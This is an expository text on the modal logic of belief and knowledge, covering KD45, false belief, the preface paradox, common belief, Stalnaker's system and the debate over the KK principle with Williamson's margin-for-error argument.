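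Satisfiability remains NP-complete when axiom 4 is added to K5, but Bednarczyk and colleagues found that the axiom makes a difference once the language has operators that count how many worlds a world accesses and how many access it. Satisfiability is then in NP for K45 but complete for NEXPTIME, a much larger class, for K5. Their proof for K5 uses lanterns that access only part of a cluster. The worlds in the cluster represent the cells of a grid with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, and each lantern picks out adjacent cells. In K45 a lantern that accesses one cell must access them all, so it cannot pick out neighbours.

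With two or more agents, satisfiability in KD45 becomes PSPACE-complete. Each agent's relation still satisfies R(v) = R(w) whenever v is in R(w), but one agent's beliefs can vary across the worlds that another leaves open. Suppose there are three worlds, w, v and u, and p is false only at u. At w and v, Bob leaves open both w and v, and at u he leaves open only u. At v and u, Ann leaves open both v and u, and at w she leaves open only w. At w, both of them believe p, and Ann believes that Bob does. But Bob does not believe that Ann believes p, because he leaves open v, where she leaves open u.

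If we lengthen this chain by alternating Ann's links with Bob's, and make p false only at the far end, Ann and Bob can agree about p through more levels of belief about each other's beliefs before the agreement fails. Nested beliefs involving several agents therefore do not collapse. Adding an operator for common belief makes satisfiability EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

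## Why the belief relation need not be reflexive

KD45 leaves out axiom T, Bφ → φ, which is valid on a frame if and only if the frame is reflexive.

Suppose that a frame is reflexive and that Bφ is true at w under some valuation. Then φ is true at every world in R(w). Since w is one of those worlds, φ is true at w.

Suppose a frame is not reflexive, so some world w does not access itself. Let p be false at w and true everywhere else. Then p is true at every world in R(w), so Bp is true at w. But p is false at w, so Bp → p fails there.

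### False belief and the actual world

The argument against requiring reflexivity is short.

1. Agents sometimes have false beliefs, so a theory of belief must allow a world w where Bφ is true and φ is false.
2. If Bφ is true at w, then φ is true at every world in R(w).
3. Since φ is false at w, w is not in R(w).
4. A theory that requires every world to access itself therefore excludes this agent.

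Line 2 is part of the truth clause for B, and lines 3 and 4 follow from the lines before them, so only line 1 is open to dispute. Nobody denies that it holds of actual people, and it can hold of idealised agents too. Caie notes that an ideal belief state, as doxastic logic usually describes it, may contain errors. The agent is idealised in how she reasons and in what she believes about herself, but she can still have bad evidence. A traveller who reads a departure time off a faulty board can draw every consequence of it, be right about all her own beliefs, and still be wrong about when her train leaves.

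If we studied only agents who are never wrong, we would lose the usual way of telling belief from knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka and later Fagin and his co-authors defined the difference between the two by the failure of T for belief. Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, make the same distinction, though they admit that it is a simplification, since philosophers agree that knowledge requires more than true belief.

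A single false belief excludes the actual world from the accessible worlds. In models that compute accessibility from a stock of explicit beliefs, one false sentence in the stock is enough. The converse also holds if we count every set of worlds as a proposition. The agent then believes the proposition R(w) at w, because it is true at every world in R(w), and this belief is false if w is not in R(w). So w is accessible from itself exactly when everything the agent believes at w is true. However, the language may have no sentence for the false proposition, as in the version of the rain example where it was raining at both worlds.

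Dropping the reflexivity requirement does not make the relation irreflexive. If it were irreflexive, no world would access itself, and the agent would have a false belief at every world, which is no more plausible than her never having one. KD45 also rules out irreflexivity, because by seriality each world accesses some world v, and by Euclideanness v accesses itself. In the original rain example, w does not access itself, because the agent is wrong there about the weather. She has the same beliefs at v, but it is dry there, so she is right, and v accesses itself.

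No axiom could require irreflexivity. Take a frame of two worlds that access only each other, and another with a single world that accesses itself. If we copy any valuation on the single world to both worlds of the pair, all three worlds satisfy the same formulas. So any formula valid on the irreflexive pair is also valid on the single reflexive world.

### Adding reflexivity to a Euclidean relation

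A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive, so it is an equivalence relation. For symmetry, suppose w accesses v. Since w also accesses itself by reflexivity, v accesses w by the Euclidean property. For transitivity, suppose w accesses v and v accesses u. Since v also accesses w by symmetry, w accesses u by the Euclidean property.

Adding T to KD45 therefore gives S5, and no world can then lie outside a cluster, as w does in the rain example.

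Making the relation reflexive changes more than the agent's false beliefs. Suppose we make w access itself in that example, so that R(w) = {w, v}. Euclideanness then requires v to access w, so the agent no longer has any opinion about the weather at either world. She loses her true belief at v that it is dry, because she would have held the same belief at w, where it is false. If we instead make w access only itself, she is right about the weather at both worlds, but only because her beliefs now change with it.

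Symmetry also has its own axiom, φ → B¬B¬φ, which means that if something is true, the agent believes that she has not ruled it out. This fails in the original rain example, where it is raining at w but she believes that she believes it is dry. An agent who satisfied the axiom could never be confidently wrong, and her beliefs about her own mind would depend on whether it was raining.

### Believing that one's beliefs are true

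Although a KD45 agent may be wrong, she believes of each of her beliefs that it is true. B(Bφ → φ) is valid on every Euclidean frame, because every accessible world in such a frame accesses itself, and Bφ → φ is true at any world that accesses itself. The formula is valid on exactly the frames with this property, which is called secondary reflexivity. If w accesses a world v that does not access itself, let p be false at v and true everywhere else. Then Bp is true at v but p is false there, so Bp → p is false at v and B(Bp → p) is false at w.

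We can also derive B(Bφ → φ) from axiom 5 by considering two cases. If the agent believes φ, she also believes the weaker claim Bφ → φ. If she does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 she believes that she does not, and therefore believes Bφ → φ, which follows from ¬Bφ.

The derivation shows how modest this self-trust is. When she believes φ, she accepts the conditional because she accepts φ, and her record as a judge of such matters plays no part. When she does not believe φ, she accepts it because she thinks its first half is false. (Löb's theorem makes the same trust ruinous for a reasoner whose beliefs are the theorems of a system that can describe its own proofs, a difficulty that *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines for several logics of belief.)

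### The preface paradox

An author believes every sentence in her new book. She has also found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she believes this one contains at least one too. She seems entirely reasonable, yet her beliefs cannot all be true. David Makinson described this case, known as the preface paradox, in 1965. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that the name refers to the prefaces in which authors thank their helpers and take responsibility for any remaining errors.

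If she believes each of the book's sentences, s₁ to sₙ, at w, then each is true at every world in R(w), and so is their conjunction. If she also believes that the book contains an error, the conjunction is false at all those worlds. She can hold all these beliefs only if R(w) is empty, which axiom D forbids. This argument uses neither of the introspection axioms, so giving them up would not help her.

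She could restore consistency by giving up the belief that the book contains a mistake. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* compares this with Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a large lottery with one winning ticket, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but these beliefs cannot all be true. The sentences of a book can all be true, so the author can keep believing them if she gives up the belief that one is mistaken. But that would mean ignoring her own record. If she instead withdrew every belief involved in the conflict, she would have no beliefs left about the subject of her book.

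A more popular reply uses degrees of belief. Suppose the book has 300 sentences, and she gives each a probability of 99% and treats them as independent. The probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. According to Richard Foley's Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a sentence when its probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 90%, she rationally believes each sentence and also believes that at least one of them is false. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) remarks that it is not paradoxical for a conjunction to be less probable than its parts, since the probabilities of independent sentences multiply.

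This reply requires giving up the principle that whoever believes two sentences believes their conjunction. Others reject that principle directly, without defining belief by probability. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) defines belief in terms of arguments, and the principle fails for this notion too. The paper notes that if being rational means being willing and able to follow logical rules, then the principle makes a demand on the agent's deductive ability part of belief itself. Foley treats conjunction as a rule for deduction but not for belief.

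This is a considerable drawback, because we usually combine our beliefs when we argue from them, and a believer of this kind cannot always do so. She cannot always rely on a weaker form of closure either. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out that for beliefs defined by a threshold, closure under conjunction is equivalent to closure under logical consequence. The paper therefore looks for the conditions under which such beliefs are closed.

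The author in the paradox can still believe Bφ → φ for each sentence φ, provided she is certain which sentences she believes. If she believes φ, then Bφ → φ is as probable as φ, so its probability exceeds the threshold. If she does not believe φ, she is certain that Bφ is false, so the conditional has probability 1. She therefore trusts each of her beliefs taken singly, and still believes that some sentence in the book is false. The paradox is an objection to closure under conjunction, which every Kripke model imposes, and not to this limited self-trust.

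KD45 fits better if we read B as certainty. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) defines certainty as probability 1 and proves that KD45 is its complete logic when there is one fixed probability function. In these models the agent can be certain of something false, but the worlds where she is have probability 0, so she is certain that she is not wrong. Likewise, an author who was certain of every sentence in her book would be certain that it had no errors, and would have no reason to apologize for errors in the preface.

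### Believing that something one believes is false

The author in the paradox has a definite list of sentences in mind. Most of us also believe something vaguer, that some belief of ours is false, although we cannot say which. To express this we need quantifiers over propositions. *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification* (Ding 2021) extends KD45 with such quantifiers, which can formalise "everything I believe is true" and its negation, "something I believe is false", written ∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p).

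If p ranges over all sets of worlds, the claim that the agent believes some false p is false at every world that accesses itself. On a Euclidean frame, every world the agent leaves open accesses itself, so she believes that she has no false beliefs. If her beliefs are also consistent, she cannot believe that she has a false one. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, regards this as a defect because people are often wrong, and offers two other interpretations that make believing that one has a false belief compatible with KD45.

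One of Steinsvold's two interpretations keeps the usual accessibility relation but replaces the standard quantifiers with "bisimulation quantifiers". Under this interpretation, ∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p) is true at a world if Bp ∧ ¬p is true at a matching world of some model that may differ from the original over p but otherwise satisfies the same formulas. Such a model always exists in KD45. We add a copy of the world outside the cluster, let it access the whole cluster, and make p false at the copy and true throughout the cluster. The claim that the agent has a false belief is therefore true at every world, so the agent believes it. However, the claim is now weaker, because it means only that a false belief is consistent with the rest of the description. Steinsvold's other interpretation uses topology. *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers* (Dekker 2024) gives axioms that are complete for both interpretations,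 which proves that they make the same formulas valid.

Another option is to keep the ordinary quantifier and give up negative introspection. Axioms D and 4 both hold when the worlds are the natural numbers and each number accesses exactly the larger ones, and so never itself. The agent then has a false belief at every world, and at 0 she believes that she has one. However, everything she believes at 0 is true at all the larger numbers, so the false beliefs she expects to have are ones she holds at those numbers but not at 0. The preface writer instead suspects that some of the beliefs she actually has are false, and no Kripke model with a serial relation can represent that.

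### Common belief

Errors have further effects when agents have beliefs about each other. Suppose that Ann is organising a concert, and let p be "the concert is cancelled". At the actual world, w, the concert is going ahead and Ann believes this. Bob has seen a false announcement and believes that the concert is cancelled, that Ann believes this too, and that all of this is common belief between them. We can represent the case with two worlds, writing Cφ for "φ is common belief".

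| World | p | Ann accesses | Bob accesses | Cp | C¬Cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | false | w | v | false | false |
| v | true | v | v | true | false |

Ann's and Bob's relations are both serial, and each agent has the same beliefs in every world that agent considers possible, so both relations satisfy KD45. A proposition is common belief at a world exactly when it is true at every world reachable from there by a path of Ann's and Bob's arrows. From w we can reach both w and v, and p is false at w, so p is not common belief at w. From v we can reach only v, where p is true, so p is common belief at v. Since v is reachable from w, it is not common belief at w that p is not common belief. Negative introspection, ¬Cp → C¬Cp, therefore fails for common belief, although it holds for each agent's own beliefs.

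The relation for common belief in this model is the same as that of the employee who lacked negative introspection. It is reflexive because Ann's relation is, so whatever Ann and Bob commonly believe is true. Bob's error still makes him wrong about what they commonly believe.

The two-world model comes from Bonanno and Nehring's *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief* (1999), but the result is older. Colombetti showed in *Formal semantics for mutual belief* (1993) that mutual belief need not satisfy negative introspection when private beliefs satisfy KD45, which he calls "Weak S5". Lismont and Mongin reached a similar conclusion with a three-world model.

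Bonanno and Nehring also show that adding negative introspection for common belief to KD45 is equivalent to adding the principle BᵢCφ → Cφ for every agent i. This principle means that whoever believes something to be common belief is right about that, and Bob violates it.

For one direction, suppose that common belief satisfies negative introspection and that Cφ is false. Then ¬Cφ is common belief, so agent i believes ¬Cφ and, being consistent, does not believe Cφ. For the other direction, suppose that nobody is ever wrong in believing that something is common belief, and again that Cφ is false. Then agent i does not believe Cφ, and by axiom 5 she believes that she does not. She also believes that if φ is common belief then she believes that it is, since this conditional holds at every world. So she believes ¬Cφ. The same reasoning applies to every agent at every world where Cφ is false,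 so ¬Cφ is true at every world along every path and is therefore common belief.

In a companion study of agents who have both knowledge and belief, Bonanno and Nehring (1998) consider a stronger condition called "intersubjective caution", which says that an agent who believes that something is common belief knows that it is. Since whatever is known is true, an agent who satisfies this condition cannot make Bob's mistake.

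If every agent's relation is an equivalence relation, the failure disappears. Each arrow then has an arrow back, so we can reverse any path. If v is reachable from w, the same worlds are therefore reachable from both. If φ is false at some world reachable from w, that world is also reachable from v, so Cφ is false at v. In the example, Bob would have to consider both worlds possible at w and at v, so he would no longer believe that the concert was cancelled, and Cp would be false at both worlds.

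Bonanno and Nehring point out that this remedy has much stronger consequences for a group, because the truth axiom then restricts what people can believe about each other's beliefs as well as linking each person's beliefs to the world. If everyone's beliefs are true at every world, then everyone believes that everyone else's beliefs are true. So if Ann believes that Bob believes something, she must believe it herself. At w she believes that Bob thinks the concert is cancelled, and she thinks that he is wrong. If both their relations were reflexive, he could not be wrong and she could not think that he was. A theory of belief needs to allow people to attribute errors to others, even if nobody it describes makes any.

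Common belief does keep part of what Euclideanness provides. In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2026) notes that C(Cφ → φ) is valid when individual beliefs satisfy KD45. Some agent accesses each reachable world, and because that agent's relation is Euclidean, the agent also accesses the world from itself. The group therefore commonly believes that if it commonly believes φ, then φ is true. Andreas Herzig had conjectured that adding this formula to D and 4 gave a complete logic of common belief. Ågotnes proves that a further axiom is needed, which depends on the number of agents.

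Suppose there are two agents and we can reach three worlds from w. Then at least two of the three paths begin with arrows of the same agent. By Euclideanness, the worlds where those two arrows end access each other, so from either of them we can reach two of the original three worlds. This need not be so with three agents. Suppose that each agent accesses exactly one world from w, a different one for each agent, and that from each of those worlds all three agents access only that world. Then we can reach three worlds from w, but from each of them we can reach only that world itself.

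In general, with n agents and n + 1 reachable worlds, some reachable world leads to at least two of those worlds. Ågotnes shows that for two or more agents, adding the corresponding axiom makes the logic complete. If we do not fix the number of agents in advance, Herzig's system is complete without this axiom. Some authors allow paths with no arrows, so that every world is reachable from itself. Whatever is commonly believed is then true by definition, even when individual beliefs are false, and the logic of common belief is S4.

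## Which introspection principles knowledge can keep

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. A hen there would cluck all the time, and a dog would make no sound. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, so there are four possible worlds. Zoe can tell whether there is a hen, but not whether there is a dog. One world is accessible from another when she cannot distinguish between them.

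Economists and computer scientists often treat one world as accessible from another when Zoe has the same information in both. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. By the correspondences already proved, her knowledge then satisfies the truth axiom and both introspection principles, so its logic is S5. If there is a hen and no dog, she knows that there is a hen and knows that she knows it. She does not know whether there is a dog, and she knows that she does not know.

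Negative introspection for knowledge, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, gives implausible results when the agent has a false belief. The traveller with the faulty departure board believes that her train leaves at nine, but it leaves at eight. Since nobody can know a falsehood, she does not know that it leaves at nine. Negative introspection then implies that she knows that she does not know this. But she has no reason to suspect the board, and would say that she does know.

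Hintikka rejected the principle for another reason. He held that a state in which the agent has learned more is accessible from her present state, but that her present state is not accessible from that one, because she knows less in it. The relation is then not symmetric, although any relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean must be symmetric.

### How knowledge and belief collapse

A model of both attitudes needs two accessibility relations on the same worlds. Let E(w) be the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent knows at w, and let R(w) be the set compatible with everything she believes there. The traveller's difficulty comes from four assumptions:

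- Kφ → Bφ: whoever knows something believes it.
- Bφ → BKφ: whoever believes something believes that she knows it.
- Bφ → ¬B¬φ: beliefs are consistent.
- ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ: knowledge satisfies negative introspection.

Suppose that the agent believes φ without knowing it.

1. Bφ, by assumption.
2. ¬Kφ, by assumption.
3. BKφ, from 1, since she believes that she knows what she believes.
4. K¬Kφ, from 2 by negative introspection.
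5. B¬Kφ, from 4, since she believes what she knows.
6. ¬B¬Kφ, from 3 by consistency.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so she knows everything she believes. She also believes everything she knows, so the two attitudes coincide, and by the truth axiom she has no false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this result to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. In 1993 Voorbraak pointed out that even without Bφ → BKφ, the other assumptions yield BKφ → Kφ, so nobody could wrongly believe that she knows something, as the traveller does.

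Also in 1993, van der Hoek showed that the collapse needs all four assumptions. The table shows this with the rain example, and each row drops one assumption and keeps the other three. It is raining at w and dry at v. The agent believes at both worlds that it is dry, except in the last row, where she believes everything.

| Assumption dropped | E(w) | E(v) | R(w) and R(v) | What happens at w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
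| ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | w, v | v | v | She does not know that it is dry, but does not know that she doesn't |
| Bφ → BKφ | w, v | w, v | v | She believes that it is dry and also that she does not know it |
| Kφ → Bφ | w | v | v | She knows that it is raining but believes that it is dry |
| Bφ → ¬B¬φ | w, v | w, v | none | She believes everything |

Giving up consistency achieves very little. Kφ → Bφ corresponds to the condition that R(w) ⊆ E(w), and Bφ → BKφ to the condition that E(v) ⊆ R(w) for every v in R(w). If R(w) has a member v, then v is also in E(w), so E(w) ⊆ E(v) by Euclideanness, and therefore E(w) ⊆ R(w). An agent who meets the other three conditions thus either knows everything she believes or, as in the last row, believes everything.

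Halpern found in 1996 that it is enough to restrict Kφ → Bφ to sentences without K or B, so we need not give it up entirely, which looks equally unattractive. To see how this works, add a second dry world u to the example. Let w and u access each other and themselves for knowledge, let v access only itself, and let the agent believe at all three worlds that she is at v. At w she believes whatever she knows about the weather, because u and v have the same weather. However, she also knows that she does not know that it is dry, yet believes that she does know it, so Kφ → Bφ fails for a sentence about her own knowledge.

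Most theories give up one of the assumptions in the first two rows. The logics that von Kutschera, Lenzen, van der Hoek and Stalnaker proposed for knowledge all lie between S4 and S5 and lack negative introspection.

### Stalnaker's definition of belief

In 2006 Stalnaker proposed a system that Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018), in *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection*, set out and extend. Knowledge obeys S4, so it satisfies the truth axiom and positive introspection. The axioms for belief are consistency, Kφ → Bφ and Bφ → BKφ, together with two principles that give the agent knowledge of her own beliefs:

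- Bφ → KBφ: whoever believes something knows that she believes it.
- ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ: whoever does not believe something knows that she does not.

Belief and knowledge are treated differently because belief is one's own state of mind, while knowledge also depends on whether the belief is true, which one cannot access directly. The traveller can know that she believes her train leaves at nine, but she cannot tell by introspection that this belief is not knowledge.

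In this system Bφ is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ, so the agent believes φ exactly when, for all she knows, she knows φ. Suppose she believes φ. Then she believes that she knows φ, and since her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that she does not know it. Knowledge implies belief, so she does not know that she does not know φ, which is ¬K¬Kφ. Now suppose she does not believe φ. Then she knows that she does not believe it. She also knows that knowing φ requires believing it, so she knows that she does not know φ, and ¬K¬Kφ is false.

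We can therefore drop belief from the language and define it in terms of knowledge. The consistency axiom then becomes ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, which requires the knowledge relation to be directed, which means that any two worlds accessible from the same world must access some world in common. Adding this axiom to S4 gives S4.2, and S4.2 with the definition of belief is equivalent to Stalnaker's original system.

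Belief defined in this way obeys KD45, as can be seen in a finite model. By directedness, there is at least one world that every member of E(w) accesses. Let F be the set of all such worlds. If Kφ is true at some world in E(w), then φ is true throughout F, because that world accesses all of F. Conversely, if φ is true throughout F, then Kφ is true at every member of F, because by transitivity members of F access only each other. These members are in E(w), because w is itself in E(w) and so accesses all of F. So ¬K¬Kφ is true at w exactly when φ is true throughout F, which makes F the set R(w) of worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs. R(w) has at least one member and is the same for every world in E(w), so the belief relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean.

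In this system, a belief can be false, and a true belief may not be knowledge. Suppose someone sees lights in a shop and concludes that it is open. At world w it is open, but the staff never turn off the lights. At u it is closed, but the lights are still on. At v it is open, and the lights are on only during opening hours. For knowledge, w and u each access all three worlds, while v accesses only itself. Every world accesses v, and v accesses nothing else, so at every world she believes she is at v. At w her belief that the shop is open is true, but she does not know it, because she cannot rule out u. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she cannot rule out v, where she would have it. Klein and colleagues use a similar model to prove that knowledge in Stalnaker's system is more than true belief.

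The contentious axiom is Bφ → BKφ. Many of us believe that a restaurant is open on Mondays without believing that we know it. Stalnaker meant something closer to subjective certainty, which Klein and colleagues compare with what Lenzen called being convinced. Following Lenzen, they think there are several concepts of belief, each with its own logic. That seems the right way to treat the collapse too. Someone who thinks of belief as conviction has reason to keep Bφ → BKφ and give up negative introspection for knowledge, while someone interested in weaker opinions can do the reverse.

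### Fallible belief with fully introspective knowledge

Models that drop Bφ → BKφ can keep an equivalence relation for knowledge and a KD45 relation for belief. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* connects the two through three axioms, each with its own condition on the relations.

| Linking axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Kφ → Bφ | R(w) is a subset of E(w) |
| Bφ → KBφ | If v is in E(w), then R(v) is a subset of R(w) |
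| ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ | If v is in E(w), then R(w) is a subset of R(v) |

An equivalence relation divides the worlds into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same cell. The last two conditions imply that she has the same beliefs throughout a cell, and the first implies that the worlds compatible with those beliefs all lie inside it. We can therefore draw the model as a set of cells, with some worlds in each marked as compatible with her beliefs. The agent believes what is true at all the marked worlds in her cell and knows what is true at all the worlds in it. If the actual world is unmarked, some of her beliefs may be false.

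The belief relation R determines the knowledge relation E. Suppose w and v are in the same cell of E. By seriality, v has a belief arrow to some world x, and w also has an arrow to x because the agent has the same beliefs at w and v. So belief arrows connect any two worlds in a cell, and they never leave the cell. E is therefore the smallest equivalence relation that contains R, and the agent knows φ exactly when φ is true at every world of the model where she has the same beliefs as she actually has.

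This standard is severe. If the model includes a world where the traveller has all her actual beliefs but the board is faulty, she does not know when her train leaves, even at worlds where the board works. She also knows, and so believes, that she does not know. At such worlds she believes "my train leaves at nine, but I don't know that it does". This sounds similar to Moore's sentence if belief is conviction, but it is an ordinary belief for someone who merely thinks that the train leaves at nine.

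The standard suits distributed computing better, which is where the hypergraph models come from. There, an agent is a component of a system, and its local state records the events it has observed. We can then ask what that state guarantees about the rest of the system. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* also gives each agent local variables that describe only that agent, and assumes that the agent is never wrong about them, so its errors can only concern other agents.

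### Williamson's margin for error

Both Stalnaker's system and the models with cells include positive introspection for knowledge, Kφ → KKφ, which philosophers call the KK principle. Stalnaker accepted it only provisionally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects the dispute over this principle to the debate between internalists and externalists. On a typical internalist theory, knowledge is true belief for adequate reasons, and we can tell by reflection whether our reasons are adequate. Externalists such as reliabilists make knowledge depend on facts that the agent may be unable to check, so it is less clear why she should always be able to know that she knows.

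Timothy Williamson's argument against KK, from *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), starts from the inexactness of our senses. Suppose a woman is looking at a tree 10 units tall. Heights come in whole units, and she cannot distinguish heights one unit apart by sight. So if the tree is n units tall, then for all she knows, its height is n − 1, n or n + 1.

| Actual height | Heights she leaves open | Knows that it is 9 to 11 | Knows that it is 8 to 12 |
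|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8, 9, 10 | no | yes |
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | yes | yes |
| 11 | 10, 11, 12 | no | yes |

This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, because 10 accesses 9 and 9 accesses 8, but 10 does not access 8. When the tree is 10 units tall, she knows that it is between 9 and 11 units tall. But she does not know that she knows this, because for all she knows the tree is 9 units tall, and if it were, she would not know that it is between 9 and 11. She does know that she knows that it is between 8 and 12. Each further level of knowledge widens the range by one unit in each direction. She knows that the tree is at least 1 unit tall, and this claim stays true with up to nine repetitions of "I know that" in front of it, but becomes false with ten.

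Negative introspection fails here too. When the tree is 10 units tall, she does not know that it is at most 10. But for all she knows, it is 9, and if it were, she would know that it is at most 10. So she does not know that she lacks this knowledge.

The model shows that KK can fail, but an opponent may reject the model. Williamson argues that KK must fail if some other plausible claims are true. The main one is a margin-for-error principle: if she knows that the tree is not n units tall, then it is not n + 1 units tall. Otherwise she would be ruling out a height that she cannot tell from the real one. She can discover this about her eyesight by reflection, so Williamson assumes that she knows it.

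She also knows that the tree is not 0 units tall. By KK, she knows that she knows this. She can then deduce from the margin principle, and so come to know, that the tree is not 1 unit tall. By KK, she knows that she knows this too, so she can deduce that it is not 2 units tall. After ten rounds she knows that it is not 10 units tall, which is impossible, because the tree is 10 units tall and nobody can know a falsehood.

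Someone who accepts the margin principle, that she knows it and that she can extend her knowledge by deduction must therefore reject KK. These claims are consistent, since they are all true in the model.

The model also has the odd consequence that she can know something even when it is improbable on her evidence that she knows it. When the tree is 10 units tall, she knows that it is between 9 and 11 units tall. She leaves open three heights, but she would know this at only one of them. If the three are equally probable on her evidence, the probability that she knows it is 1/3. Cohen (2021), in *Dynamic Introspection*, works through the same calculation for someone reading an unmarked clock, and reports that Williamson can adjust such models to make the probability as low as he likes.

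### Replies from normal conditions

Daniel Greco (2014) and Stalnaker (2015) defend KK. Goodman and Salow (2017), in *Taking a chance on KK*, class both defences as "normal conditions" approaches, on which knowledge depends on what happens when things are normal. Suppose, for example, that in normal conditions a tree looks at most one unit taller or shorter than it is. If the tree looks 10 units tall, the woman looking at it leaves open that it is 9, 10 or 11 units tall. The tree looks 10 units tall in each of these cases, so she leaves open the same heights in all of them. The accessibility relation is therefore transitive, and KK holds.

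This model violates the margin principle. If the tree is 9 units tall but looks 10, she knows that it is not 8. A defender of the principle will object that a tree 8 units tall could easily have looked the same to her. A defender of the model can reply that this would have been abnormal, and that she is entitled to assume that things are normal. They disagree about whether knowledge must exclude error in every similar situation or only in every normal one. The inexactness of our senses does not settle this, since both sides accept it.

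Goodman and Salow build a theory of knowledge on this idea. They assume that some states are more normal than others, and some *far* more normal. An agent may ignore a state if her evidence is compatible with another that is far more normal. The states that remain are those accessible under R. Her knowledge is compatible with these states, plus any others compatible with her evidence that are at least as normal as the actual state. The accessibility relation for knowledge is therefore transitive, and the resulting logic of knowledge and belief is Stalnaker's.

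In their main example, someone flips 1,000 fair coins in order and stops at the first heads. Suppose that a run of ten tails could easily happen, but that any longer run is far less normal than an immediate heads. You then believe that the first heads will come by coin 11. If it actually comes at coin 20, your belief is false. You do not know that it will come by coin 11, but you do know that it will come by coin 20, because every earlier result is more normal than the actual one.

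The example also gives an argument against KK that does not depend on eyesight. Plausibly, if a fair coin will be flipped, you do not know that it will not land tails. Unless you are a sceptic about the future, you know that the last coin in the row won't be flipped. So there is a last coin that, for all you know, will be flipped. You know that this coin will not land tails, because if it did, the flipper would go on to the next one, which you know won't be flipped. By KK, you know that you know this. If you also know the principle about fair coins, you can deduce that the coin won't be flipped, which contradicts the assumption that, for all you know, it will be.

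Goodman and Salow reject the principle about coins and keep KK. In their model, when coin 20 is going to land heads, you know beforehand that it will not land tails, though it is fair and will be flipped. They acknowledge that this is a drawback, but point out that you lose this knowledge as you watch the game. After 14 tails in a row, a first heads anywhere from coin 15 to coin 25 is normal enough to take seriously, so you no longer know that it will come by coin 20.

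Goodman and Salow note in a footnote that if we also count as possible any state that is only slightly less normal than the actual one, the same structures give knowledge a margin for error, and KK fails. One can therefore use normality to defend KK, but accepting the normality theory doesn't commit one to KK. Their later paper, *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), reduces normality to probability and applies the theory to inexact measurements.

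### Knowing that one knows by looking at the world

In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow accept that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the agent could not easily have had a false belief on the same basis. Their example is Mr Magoo, whose estimates of the height of trees can be wrong by up to 5 inches. Looking at a tree of 100 inches, he can know at most that it is at least 95 inches tall. He seems unable to know that he knows this, because the tree could easily have been 98 inches tall. He would then still have believed that it was at least 95 inches tall, but he could have known at most that it was at least 93.

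Das and Salow reply by asking how people find out what they know. Someone wondering whether to take an address book on holiday goes through her friends' addresses rather than examining her mind, and if they come to her, she concludes that she knows them. She follows the rule "if p, believe that you know p". In Das and Salow's terms, an agent *follows* this rule only if she knows p, and merely *tries* to follow it if she believes p without knowing it. A belief that results from following the rule is therefore always true.

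Whether Mr Magoo's belief that he knows is safe depends on what we count as its basis. If the basis is following the rule, he could not have had a false belief on that basis. Had the tree been 98 inches tall, he would only have been trying to follow the rule. If the basis is trying to follow the rule, his belief is unsafe.

Das and Salow defend the first answer by analogy with ordinary deduction. Suppose a woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep nearly escaped, and if it had, someone else would have told her falsely that there was a sheep in the field. If the basis of her inferred belief were "trying to deduce", the belief would be unsafe, and she would fail to know an obvious consequence of something she knows. So the basis of a deduction must be following the rule, and they argue that the same should hold for beliefs about knowledge.

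A critic could count the source of the original belief as part of the basis. The woman's belief would then rest on both sight and deduction, so deduction could still give her knowledge, but Mr Magoo would not know that he knows. Das and Salow answer that the basis of a belief should help to explain why it is true, and that the particular source is irrelevant to that explanation. The claim that the source is irrelevant is the most debatable step, since the reliability of the woman's eyesight does seem relevant to why she is right about the sheep.

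Even if Mr Magoo's belief is safe, his knowledge of his own margin still poses a problem. If he knows that he knows by sight that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, and knows that he needs a margin of 5 inches, he can deduce that it is at least 100 inches tall. He need not be able to repeat the deduction if the margin applies only to what he knows by sight. But it is surprising that a man with poor eyesight could work out such a precise limit by thinking about what he knows. A defender of KK who keeps the margin for perception must either accept this or deny that Magoo knows exactly how large his margin is.

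Cohen's reply also distinguishes knowledge gained by looking from knowledge in general. Ann glances at a clock at 12:17 and cannot distinguish times one minute apart. If a reliable oracle tells her that it is not between 12:00 and 12:16, she knows that it is not 12:16, although the actual time is only one minute later. The margin principle is then false of her knowledge, so it can only apply to what people learn from inexact observation.

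Cohen therefore describes Ann's knowledge before and after the glance separately. At 12:17, the experience of a time between 12:16 and 12:18 lets her know that the time is in that range, but at 12:16 the same experience would not, because of her margin. Before looking, she does not know whether such an experience would give her that knowledge. On this analysis, the contradiction arises only if we assume that people can know beforehand what an observation will teach them. Cohen rejects that assumption and keeps KK.

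### Belief when knowledge is not introspective

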